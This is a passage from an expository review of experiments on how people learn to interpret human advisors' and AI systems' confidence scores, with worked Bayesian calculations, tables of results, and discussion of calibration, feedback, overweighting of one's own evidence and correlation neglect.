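| Equally accurate, one calibrated and one overconfident | 15 points to the calibrated | None |

All three corrections require the same arithmetic, but people made only the first. They seem to have trusted players with a better overall record more, and otherwise taken confidence at face value. Simple error correction does not easily explain this, because it should lower trust in an overconfident player, who fails more often than expected. However, participants only watched during the 120 trials, so they may not have formed expectations that errors could correct. The confidence scale also had no numbers, only labels such as "I don't know" and "Definitely right", and people may not have read it as the experimenters intended. In the overconfident pair, individuals also varied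 widely around the average of zero.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) studied how people use advisors' confidence when making their own decisions. On each of 500 trials, 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots. On most trials they then heard one of four advisors answer with "I'm sure" or "I think", and could revise their own answer and confidence. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%, and in each pair only one advisor's confidence was informative. The last column shows how often someone with no other evidence could be right by making the best use of each advisor.

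| Advisor | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Best use of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, informative confidence | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% accurate, uninformative confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% accurate, informative confidence | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| 60% accurate, uninformative confidence | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The most useful advisor was one of the two less accurate ones. With only two possible answers, advice that is right 20% of the time is good evidence for the other answer, so participants could follow this advisor when the advisor was sure and choose the opposite answer when the advisor was unsure. On average, participants still rated the advisors with 80% accuracy as more competent.

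Participants did learn something about what confidence was worth, since sounding sure added more to an advisor's influence when that advisor's confidence was informative, but the difference was small. The published effect sizes imply that sounding sure added about 70% as much influence for uninformative advisors as for informative ones, when it should have added none. Among participants who got feedback, the figure was at least about 50%. The researchers found no notable changes over the session, in which participants met each advisor 100 times, so more practice might not have helped much.

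Zonca and colleagues had 89 people estimate the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisors, for 54 trials each. Some advisors were 20 points more or less accurate than the participant, or 20 points more or less confident. One advisor's confidence correlated with its accuracy at about 0.7, and another's didn't correlate at all. Participants adapted to these differences, but fell well short of a Bayesian calculation based on the same information. They gave too much weight to their own judgments and confidence, and they didn't consistently apply what they knew about an advisor to individual pieces of advice. Both errors persisted in a second experiment, even though the researchers told participants their own characteristics and each advisor's.

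Fischer and Harvey's participants did benefit from being told about past errors, probably because people can use a forecaster's average error to set one weight for every forecast. To use an advisor's confidence properly, they have to work out a new weight on every trial.

### The cost of having an opinion

Forming an opinion first can make people worse at using other people's opinions. In the first study of *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011), 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half saw each food's name, made their own estimate, and then saw estimates from five other people. The rest saw a letter in place of the name, along with estimates from six other people.

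| Estimate | Average error in calories |
|---|---|
| Students' own first estimates | 91 |
| Final estimates when students knew the food | 76 |
| Final estimates when the food was hidden | 66 |
| Simple average of all six opinions | 55 |

Students who knew the food left their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions to use, but their final estimates were only about as accurate as an average of two opinions chosen at random. They were also more confident than the students who didn't know the food. In a second study, 89 people gave no first estimate and the same gap appeared, so knowing the food was enough to cause it.

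These advisors were anonymous and changed with every question, so the students could not learn who was reliable. But in Zonca and colleagues' experiments, people favored their own judgments even with feedback after every trial. Harvey and Harries (2004) found that people were worse at combining forecasts from more knowledgeable advisors if they had already made their own forecasts. People even gave extra weight to forecasts that the experimenters had falsely labeled as the participants' own.

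People often rely too much on a single abstract numerical cue but usually rely too little on a single advisor. In the advice task, their own opinion is effectively a second cue, and they overrate it. Hiding the case removes that cue, which helped in the calorie study because the students' own estimates were no better than anyone else's. An expert who knew much more than the advisors would do worse without it, so it is reasonable for experts to discount advice somewhat. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people did discount advice more.

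### What could apply to an AI

The preference for one's own opinion probably carries over to AI. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two possible causes: people stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Neither cause requires a human advisor. Zonca and colleagues told participants that their advisors were artificial and avoided suggesting that the advisors had intentions, yet people still favored their own opinions.

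An AI can also have a reputation, but users need feedback to judge whether it is deserved. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant's track record affected how much it persuaded people only when they got feedback on each trial. Without feedback, people may judge advisors by how often they agree with them. In a second experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, participants without feedback rated advisors who often agreed with them as more competent, whether or not those advisors were more accurate. Even with feedback, agreement increased an advisor's influence. An AI that tended to make the same mistakes as its users could therefore gain their trust.

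Findings about advisors' motives are harder to apply to AI. Students in the 2008 risk experiment put more trust in advisors who shared their values. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, reviews evidence that people take more advice when they think the advisor wants to help, and less when they are competing with the advisor. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice may be sensible outside the laboratory, where advisors can mislead. Users might be similarly suspicious of the company behind an AI, especially when the AI recommends a purchase. Even experienced participants in *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. Such politeness may be weaker or absent with an AI.

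People can choose which advisors to consult, whereas most cue-learning experiments show everyone the same cues. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants who got feedback overwhelmingly chose accurate advisors. AI users can also switch to a better model, but someone who stops consulting a model stops learning about it and may never correct a bad impression based on a few early errors.

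Users also choose which answers to check, and an advisor's confidence can discourage them from checking. In their second study, Sah and colleagues offered some participants feedback on their advisor's accuracy in exchange for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants chose to get feedback on 32% of photographs when the advisor was unconfident and 13% when the advisor was confident, regardless of how accurate the advisor was. At those rates, a user would need about 130 answers from an unconfident advisor, or about 320 from a confident one, to check the 40 or so needed to discover that "90%" means 75%.

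## Experiments on learning an AI's confidence from feedback

Users who rarely check an AI's answers have little chance to learn what its confidence scores are worth. Li and Steyvers removed that obstacle in their 2026 experiment with colored dots by showing the outcome after every answer. Their experiment is the closest AI counterpart to a single-cue learning experiment. Most other experiments on AI confidence either withheld the outcomes or didn't track how people's use of the score changed.

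### Four versions of the same score

Li and Steyvers randomly gave each of their 200 participants one of four versions of the AI. All four were right half the time but differed in which confidence scores went with right and wrong answers. Participants earned one cent for each correct judgment. The last two columns show how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
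|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned a lot in about nine minutes. Those with the overconfident version accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the early trials and 19% in the late ones. They also accepted 92% of its right answers in the late trials, which suggests they had learned more than a general suspicion of the AI.

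Li and Steyvers then fitted their log-odds model to the choices, letting baseline trust and confidence sensitivity change after every trial:

| Version | Baseline trust, first trial | Baseline trust, last trial | Confidence sensitivity, first trial | Confidence sensitivity, last trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Overconfident | 0.62 | −1.9 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
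| Underconfident | 0.57 | 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Reversed | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.59 | −1.2 |

The fitted learning rates also differed. With the overconfident version, people changed their baseline trust faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29), but changed their sensitivity much faster after right answers (0.55, compared with 0.05). The underconfident version produced the opposite pattern. Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative feedback. But the design may explain part of the difference in the sensitivity rates, because wrong answers from the overconfident AI typically had scores near 50%, which barely change sensitivity in the model at any learning rate.

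### The best possible use of the score

The ideal baseline trust and sensitivity can be calculated from the way Li and Steyvers generated the scores. They drew the log-odds of each score from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the standard version, the distribution was centered on 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Since right and wrong answers were equally common, Bayes' rule gives

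log-odds that the AI is right = (difference between the centers / 0.5²) × (log-odds of the score − midpoint of the centers)

= (2 / 0.25) × (log-odds of the score − 0)

= 8 × log-odds of the score

The ideal sensitivity is therefore 8, and the ideal baseline trust is 0. For the overconfident version, the centers were 2 and 0, with a midpoint of 1, so the ideal sensitivity is still 8 but the ideal baseline trust is −8. For the underconfident version, both are 8. For the reversed version, the ideal sensitivity is −8 and the ideal baseline trust is 0.

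A calibrated score would require a sensitivity of 1, so even the standard version was far from calibrated. When it displayed 60%, it was right about 96% of the time. Participants had to learn that small differences in the score meant large differences in accuracy.

The next table compares the ideal beliefs for the overconfident version with the beliefs implied by the fitted values, using a sensitivity of 2.8. The table does not account for the rounding of displayed scores to the nearest 10%, which makes little difference.

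| Displayed score | Ideal belief that the AI is right | Belief implied by the fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Under 1% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 62% |
| 80% | 96% | 88% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 99% |

A participant should switch from "Wrong" to "Correct" at a score of about 73% (the paper gives 75%), where the ideal belief passes 50%. The fitted values imply that participants switched at about 66%. Because the AI displayed scores in steps of ten, the two thresholds lead to different choices only at 70%, where these participants should have rejected the answer but leaned toward accepting it.

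That mistake lowers accuracy only slightly. Someone who always accepted answers at 70% and above would judge the AI correctly on about 94% of trials, compared with 97% for the best strategy. Participants reached 87%, so most of their shortfall came from something other than switching at the wrong confidence level.

### Weak beliefs or noisy choices

The sensitivity of about 2.8, where 8 would be ideal, isn't comparable with the cue weights in the 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, because of how the model treats choices. People in that experiment gave the best cue about four-fifths of its proper weight. Here they seem to have given an excellent cue about a third, which would be an extreme case of flattened weights if the two figures were comparable.

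The model assumes that a person who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right will answer "Correct" on 80% of such trials, as if drawing the answer at random from the belief. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would answer "Correct" every time. Real people could do either, or something in between, or believe one thing and sometimes press the wrong button. A more general model would be

log-odds of answering "Correct" = k × (b + w × log-odds of the displayed score)

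where k measures how firmly choices follow beliefs. The choices reveal only the products k × b and k × w. Li and Steyvers in effect set k to 1.

Suppose two users of the standard version both have a baseline trust of 0, but one has a sensitivity of 2.8 and a k of 1, while the other has the ideal sensitivity of 8 and a k of 0.35. At a displayed 60%, the first believes that the AI is 76% likely to be right and the second believes that it is 96% likely, yet both answer "Correct" 76% of the time. Their answers would also match in frequency at every other score, so no number of yes-or-no choices could distinguish the two users, but asking them how likely the AI is to be right would.

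The switching point is more informative, because k cancels out of it. Noise of this kind would leave the switch at 73% in a person who had fully learned the overconfident version, so a switch at 66% suggests that people's correction for overconfidence was incomplete. It was still a large correction. The fitted values at the start of the session put the switch somewhere between 20% and 28%. (These are ratios of group averages, and individuals may have differed widely.)

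By the same measure, people with the underconfident version had almost nothing to correct. Their switching point began between 22% and 29% and ended at about 29%, close to the ideal of 27%. Their baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5, which Li and Steyvers interpret as learning that the AI was more accurate than it claimed. But their sensitivity rose in about the same proportion, so they may mainly have become firmer about a rule that was roughly right from the start.

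Unfinished learning could also keep the fitted sensitivity low. Sensitivities of 3 and 8 lead to clearly different beliefs only at scores near the switching point, and in the standard version only about 22% of trials displayed a score of 40%, 50% or 60%. People therefore had about 11 chances in 50 trials to learn how much small differences between these scores mattered.

The experiment also tests only half of flattening. On the log-odds scale, the score's validity was about 0.89 in the first three versions and −0.89 in the reversed one, both much stronger than the 0.35 of the calibrated system A in the first section. No group had a weak or useless score, so the experiment can't show whether people would give one too much weight.

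### Who learns a reversed score

Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they judged more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. By that standard, 44% of the people who used the reversed version were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The true share may be slightly higher, since someone who guessed on every trial would have about a 13% chance of passing.

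Both groups began by expecting higher scores to mean better answers. By the end, learners had an average sensitivity of −2.15 and non-learners 0.01. On average, the non-learners had stopped treating a high score as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one, as if they had decided the score was useless.

In the fitted model, the two groups changed their baseline trust at similar rates but differed greatly in how fast they changed their sensitivity. The learners' sensitivity rate was 0.14 after right answers and 0.50 after wrong ones, while the non-learners' rates were 0.04 and 0.015. This difference explains less than it seems to, because Li and Steyvers grouped people by their success, and nobody could succeed with this version without changing their sensitivity a lot.

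The reversed score was hard to learn, as experiments with abstract cues had suggested it would be. But more than half of this group learned it within 50 trials, whereas Schmitt and Dudycha's students learned little or nothing from negative cues in 150. A likely reason is that the score had much higher validity than those cues. Nearly everyone might fail to learn a reversed score that was only moderately informative.

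A more recent reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues examined who fails to revise their beliefs, although it concerned beliefs about an AI's overall accuracy and not how people read a confidence score. Some participants never changed their reported belief in 30 trials, even though their feedback was as surprising as everyone else's, with outcomes about 44 points from their stated beliefs on average. Their beliefs started and finished about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy on each task, while the other participants' beliefs moved from about 30 points away to 21. AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not separately predict which series of reports were best described as never changing. If the same is true of confidence scores, designers could not easily identify in advance which users will need to be told that a score is reversed.

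### After a run of confident errors

The AI in the dots experiment behaved the same way throughout. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) had already studied what happens when an AI's confidence scores are briefly misleading. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then saw the outcome.

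On ordinary trials the AI was right 70% of the time, with scores between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The best strategy is to accept every answer at 45% or above, which would be correct on about 91% of trials. In the main experiment, one group saw only ordinary trials. Another saw ten ordinary trials, five wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more ordinary trials. Dhuliawala and colleagues estimate that the five errors lowered the average bet by 1.4 cents. They later varied the number of errors:

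| Confident errors | Average bet after trial 40 | Correct judgments after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

People who saw no confident errors did as well as the best strategy allows, so people can apply a rule about confidence scores very consistently. This bears on the puzzle of weak beliefs and noisy choices. The possible winnings on each trial were ten times as high as in the dots experiment, so some of the apparent weakness in that experiment may have been due to a lack of care.

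After five errors, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as accurately as the control group did, but they still bet much less. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants could also bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong, so a low bet may mean that they were less sure how to read the confidence score.

Simple error correction doesn't predict such a lasting effect. With the starting values and learning rate of 0.2 from the earlier worked example, a rough calculation suggests that 45 ordinary trials would undo most of the damage. A learning rate that falls over time would fit better, because early errors would then count for more than later successes. People may also have concluded that an AI that had one bad spell could have another, in which case their caution was sensible.

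Five right answers with confidence scores of only 10% to 40% affected the bets less than confident errors did, but reduced earnings nearly as much. Participants went on to earn about 4.2 cents per trial, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

Mistrust also spread between topics. When the AI made confident errors on only trivia or only math questions, bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents for that topic and 0.53 cents for the other. Brehmer's students similarly treated two cues too much alike when they learned about both in the same session. In the AI experiment, some spread was reasonable because the same AI answered both kinds of question.

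### Scores without outcomes

People mostly take an AI's confidence score at face value when they aren't told whether its answers were right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was 70% accurate for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people worked without being told which answers were right. After ten practice tasks, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI identified it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI identified it as underconfident, both slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

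In a second experiment, another 126 people saw the outcomes of the ten practice tasks and the AI's overall accuracy on them. These figures rose to 74% and 76%. But Li and colleagues had also told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Ten outcomes were too few to reveal miscalibration, since distinguishing 80% accuracy from 70% takes about 137 trials by the sample-size formula used earlier. The experiment measured whether people knew about the miscalibration after practice, not how they learned it. Participants saw no outcomes during the 30 test tasks that followed.

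Knowing about the problem didn't fix it. The table shows how much the AI's advice raised people's accuracy in the test tasks.

| AI | No outcomes or explanation | Practice outcomes and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who knew that their AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. People who knew that it was underconfident rated its predictions as less trustworthy than did people who had not been told, although they should have trusted its answers more than the scores suggested. These results fit the doubts that Miller's and Adelman's experiments raised about warnings. Participants seem to have treated inaccurate scores as a reason to trust the AI less in general, when they should have adjusted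 the scores up or down.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. They received no outcome feedback, and the analysis did not measure learning. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the label fitted the answer (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

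All participants saw the same AI, and its labels fitted the answer on eight puzzles and misled on seven. The high and low labels together were nearly useless, and a user who had learned this would have ignored them. The 18-point difference shows how strongly people followed the labels when they couldn't find out how reliable the labels were. Participants rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they may have sensed the mismatch. But people who could partly check a puzzle themselves might have preferred good advice for that reason alone.

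A summary of a model's past accuracy partly substitutes for seeing each outcome. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had 1,224 people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants got no feedback on single predictions, but after 20 of the 40 tasks they learned the model's accuracy so far, either 55% or 95%. Some participants saw only confidence scores from 50% to 80%, and others saw only scores from 80% to 100%.

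Before the summary, among people whose model was 55% accurate, those who saw the higher scores thought its predictions were 7 percentage points more likely to be right. The midpoints of the two score ranges are 25 points apart, so the difference in belief was less than a third of the difference in scores. The scores had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model, before or after the summary. The summary had large effects on both behavior and trust, and it seems to have changed what this report calls baseline trust. The experiment is weaker evidence about confidence sensitivity, because Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw high scores with people who saw low ones and did not measure how each person's belief changed from score to score.

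### Outcomes alongside the user's own judgment

In two experiments, people who could also judge each case themselves saw the outcome after every decision, but neither research team analyzed how participants' use of the AI's confidence score developed. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort 192 blurred images into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw its confidence in every category, shown as darker or lighter shades of green.

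Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, made no significant difference with the middle one and lowered the odds by 23% with the worst. The worst classifier also had the most poorly calibrated scores, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that these misled people. If so, people were misled on average despite seeing 192 outcomes. But that average pools all the trials, so they may have been badly misled at first and recovered by the end. The confidence was also shown as shades of green, and learning what a shade is worth is probably harder than learning what a percentage is worth.

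In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) varied how much 272 people knew about an AI that predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000. Everyone made 10 practice decisions and 40 paid ones, and found out after each whether they had been right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
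| Its prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Its prediction, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. They were also the only groups to beat the 80% anyone could have reached by always copying the AI. All five groups saw outcomes, so feedback alone can't explain the differences. Feedback may have helped people use the extra information, but this wasn't tested because no group saw scores without outcomes.

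Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that about half of the AI's errors came with low confidence scores and half with misleadingly high ones. People who saw the scores followed the AI less often on the low-score errors, and more often on the high-score errors, than people who saw only the prediction. Showing the AI's measured accuracy on similar people worked about as well as showing confidence scores, which slightly weakens the case for replacing scores with measured accuracy. However, the decision tree that grouped similar cases distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time, so a better measure of local accuracy might have helped more.

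## Experiments on combining an AI's advice with one's own evidence

Participants in Behzad and colleagues' experiment could judge people's incomes without the AI, so they had to combine its advice with their own evidence. If the two sources are calibrated and independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right method is to multiply the odds. Suppose an inspector's examination makes it 70% likely that a bearing is worn (odds of 2.3 to 1), while a calibrated AI gives an 80% chance that it is sound (4 to 1 against wear). The combined odds of wear are 2.3 to 4, a 37% chance, so the inspector should side with the AI.

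An inspector who gives their own evidence double weight in log-odds will put the chance of wear at 58%. One who gives the AI half its proper weight will put it at 54%. Both wrongly call the bearing worn, and they would agree on every other bearing too, because choices depend only on the ratio of the two weights, which is the same for both inspectors. But the first has to learn to rely less on their own evidence, while the second has to learn to rely more on the AI.

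### Lens model studies of automated aids

Automation researchers applied the lens model to this problem well before chatbots. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), people identified aircraft using aids of varying quality, and some also received information about the aid based on the lens model. Those who received this information performed significantly better than those who didn't and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also followed the aid's quality more closely. This agrees with the experiments on abstract cues in which information about the task helped people more than seeing outcomes did.

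Better performance with an aid doesn't show that people weight it well. In the earlier workshop example, the inspector's achievement rises from 0.32 to 0.57 once the AI score is available, even if the inspector gives it the same weight as their own evidence. The whole gain comes from predictability, which rises from 0.40 to 0.72, while matching falls from 1 to 0.98. The aircraft experiment avoids this problem by comparing people who had the same aids, with and without the extra information. Even so, the improvement could have come from better matching, greater consistency or both.

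Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, developed more informative measures of how people respond to an aid: how often a person and the automation disagree, how far the person compromises, and how well the person can predict the automation's judgments. In a simplified task of predicting air traffic conflicts, participants learned from the automation over time, and those who were better at the task alone could also predict the automation better. Information about the automation's strategy changed how much participants disagreed with it and how far they compromised.

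An earlier test of the method, Bass and Pritchett's *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, found that participants overestimated how closely their judgments matched the automation's. People who overlook disagreements miss the cases that could teach them most about which source is better.

Bass and Pritchett measured learning, and varied the sensor noise during training and the information on the display. They did not measure blocking, which would require varying whether people encountered the automation before or after learning to use their own evidence.

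### How far people under-respond

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the clearest measurement, from an online experiment in which 1,501 people each fact-checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia. For each statement, participants saw a probability that it was true, which the researchers had recalibrated from the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could also search the web before giving their own probability, and afterwards they saw the right answer. A probability above 50% counted as a "true" verdict, and each correct verdict earned 35 cents.

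Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by copying the AI. This average hides two opposite effects:

| Displayed probability that the statement is true | Right if copying the AI | Participants right | Right if own evidence gets double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | 63% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

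People were much more accurate than the AI when it was unsure, but less accurate when it was fairly sure, at scores under 33% or over 69%. Someone who combined the AI's score with their own evidence correctly could never do worse than by copying the AI, so in those ranges people must have responded too little to its score.

The last column is a rough calculation for a user whose own evidence is independent of the AI's and would make them right 62% of the time by itself, but who gives that evidence twice its proper weight. It fits the results quite well (the 50% row fits by construction), so people seem to have given the AI about half the weight it deserved relative to their own evidence.

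To find out which weight was wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities fact-checkers reported with and without the AI's score. The fact-checkers responded to the score about as strongly as they should have, but far too strongly to their own evidence. For example, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The researchers note that earlier work had attributed under-response to too little confidence in the AI. One reason for the difference may be that these fact-checkers were told the score was calibrated and tested on whether they understood this, but still had to learn from feedback how good their own judgment was.

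Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of wrong verdicts to errors in combining evidence, a modest loss of about two percentage points of accuracy. They predicted that accuracy would be highest, at 75.1%, under an arrangement in which the AI decided cases it scored below 33% or above 69% and people who could see the score decided the rest. Hiding the score from those people would lower accuracy only to 74.8%. In a second stage with new participants, accuracy under five such arrangements was within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

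The user's own evidence also differs from an ordinary laboratory cue because the AI's advice can affect its quality. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its score was 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found that spending less time made people's own evidence only slightly less precise. But in a task where checking takes a lot of work, a confident score could leave users with much less evidence of their own.

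These accuracy figures average over all 30 statements, so they measure how people used the score but not how that use developed. They also can't show blocking, because everyone had the AI from the start.

Other experiments suggest that displaying confidence isn't enough to make people combine evidence well. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing uncrewed vehicles used an automated aid no more accurately when they could see its confidence. Earlier experiments with graded alarms did find a benefit, perhaps because their participants had a second task and less time to check the advice. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tested whether changing the format of an aid's cues would help people combine them with their own evidence, and found that it didn't.

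### Learning how good one's own judgment is

If people mainly overrate their own evidence, feedback should help by showing them how often they are wrong. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested this with a statistical equation in place of an AI. Students played attorneys and predicted whether prospective jurors favored letting terminally ill patients end their lives. They saw five facts about each juror, such as age and religious attendance. Many could also click a button to see the equation's prediction and the probability that it was right. The instructions gave the equation's accuracy on earlier cases as 77%. Its accuracy in the experiment was 74%.

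In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors. Some students were told each juror's real opinion and others were not. All of them then judged another 60 jurors without feedback. The table shows the results on those 60 jurors for the students who had access to the equation.

| | No earlier feedback | Feedback on 120 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 43% of trials | 30% of trials |
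| Average confidence | 77% | 76% |
| Judgments that were right | 65% | 65% |
| How often students thought they had been right when they disagreed with the equation | 61% | 49% |
| How often they really were | 24% | 25% |

Feedback made the students more modest when they looked back on the session, but it didn't change their confidence or accuracy during the task, or make them look at the equation more often. They disagreed with the equation on about a fifth of the jurors and were wrong on three-quarters of those, which lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. One participant in the series explained, "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling."

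The students may also have had too little evidence to learn from. If they looked at the equation on 30% of the 120 training trials and disagreed with it on a fifth of those, they saw about seven disagreements. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a student would need about 29 disagreements to establish that they were right on a quarter of them rather than half. Students could have noticed their overall error rate without looking at the equation, but that would not have told them that the equation was better.

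The second experiment, with 148 people, fits this explanation. Every 40 trials, some of them had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They had to look at the equation to answer properly, and they later looked at it on 39% to 48% of the test trials, compared with 26% to 29% for the others. But they were no less overconfident, and Sieck and Arkes suggest that these people may simply have become used to the equation.

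The third experiment finally reduced overconfidence by making people work with a summary of their own performance. The 75 students first judged 60 jurors without seeing outcomes or the equation. Half of them then saw graphs of their average confidence and accuracy, and had to answer questions from memory about the size of the gap and how to correct it. When the equation became available, these students looked at it on 68% of trials, compared with 48% for the others, and were right 68% of the time instead of 64%. The graphs contained no information about the equation, so learning about their own accuracy was enough to make people rely on it more, as Agarwal and colleagues' diagnosis would predict.

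Besides overconfidence, a low opinion of statistics seems to have been an obstacle. In the first experiment, students with a better opinion of statistics looked at the equation more often, with a correlation of 0.54.

In the third experiment, the students got the equation late, as people often get a new AI at work. But they had learned nothing from outcomes before then, and no group had the equation from the beginning, so the experiment doesn't test blocking either.

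### When the AI and the user share evidence

Multiplying the odds is wrong if the AI bases its answer on something the user has already taken into account. Suppose an inspector sees a scratch that makes wear four times as likely as not. The bearing also turns smoothly, which favors "sound" by 6 to 1. Together these give odds of wear of 4/6, or a 40% chance. The AI has only a photograph of the scratch and reports an 80% chance of wear. Its report adds no new evidence, so the inspector should stay at 40% and call the bearing sound. An inspector who treats the report as new evidence counts the scratch twice, multiplies 4/6 by 4 to get a 73% chance of wear, and calls the bearing worn.

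Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It resembles what Schmitt and Dudycha's students did when they weighted overlapping cues by their validities. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model it for AI users. In the basic version, the user and the AI each have a number of equally informative cues, and some of the cues are the same. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the user also has. The user's final belief is

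final log-odds = w_H × user's log-odds + w_A × AI's log-odds

If T_H and T_A are the numbers of cues that the user and the AI have, each multiplied by how informative a single cue is, the best weights are

w_H = (T_H − λT_A) / (T_H − λ²T_A)

w_A = T_H(1 − λ) / (T_H − λ²T_A)

If the user's evidence and the AI's don't overlap, both weights are 1. If the user and the AI have equally good evidence, both weights are 1/(1 + λ), or 0.56 when they share 80% of it. If the user already has all of the AI's evidence and more, as in the scratch case, the AI's weight is 0.

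In Kong and colleagues' model, users can depart from these weights in two ways. They may perceive only part of the overlap, or none of it, and they may multiply the AI's weight by a trust factor, which is below 1 for someone who discounts the AI. The next table applies the model, with a trust factor of 1, to an inspector who has ten cues and is right 80% of the time when working alone.

| AI's cues | Cues shared with the inspector | AI alone | Inspector who ignores the overlap | Inspector who allows for it |
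|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 72.4% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 8 | 80.0% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 80.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 88.3% | 87.1% | 88.3% |

In the first row, the AI makes the inspector's judgments slightly worse, even though it has one cue that the inspector lacks. With a trust factor of 1, this happens whenever the AI's evidence is worth less than 2λ − 1 times the user's. At an overlap of 80%, that threshold is 0.6. It falls to 0.2 at the same overlap if the trust factor is 0.5, so trusting the AI less can partly protect a user who ignores the overlap. In the last row, the inspector would do better to copy the AI.

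Ignoring the overlap lowers this inspector's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in these examples. Accuracy doesn't change in the two middle rows, where the AI's evidence is as good as the inspector's, because the best weights are equal there and an inspector who ignores the overlap also uses equal weights. Ignoring the overlap affects confidence much more. In the second row, an inspector who ignored it and felt 90% sure after combining the evidence would be right only about 77% of the time.

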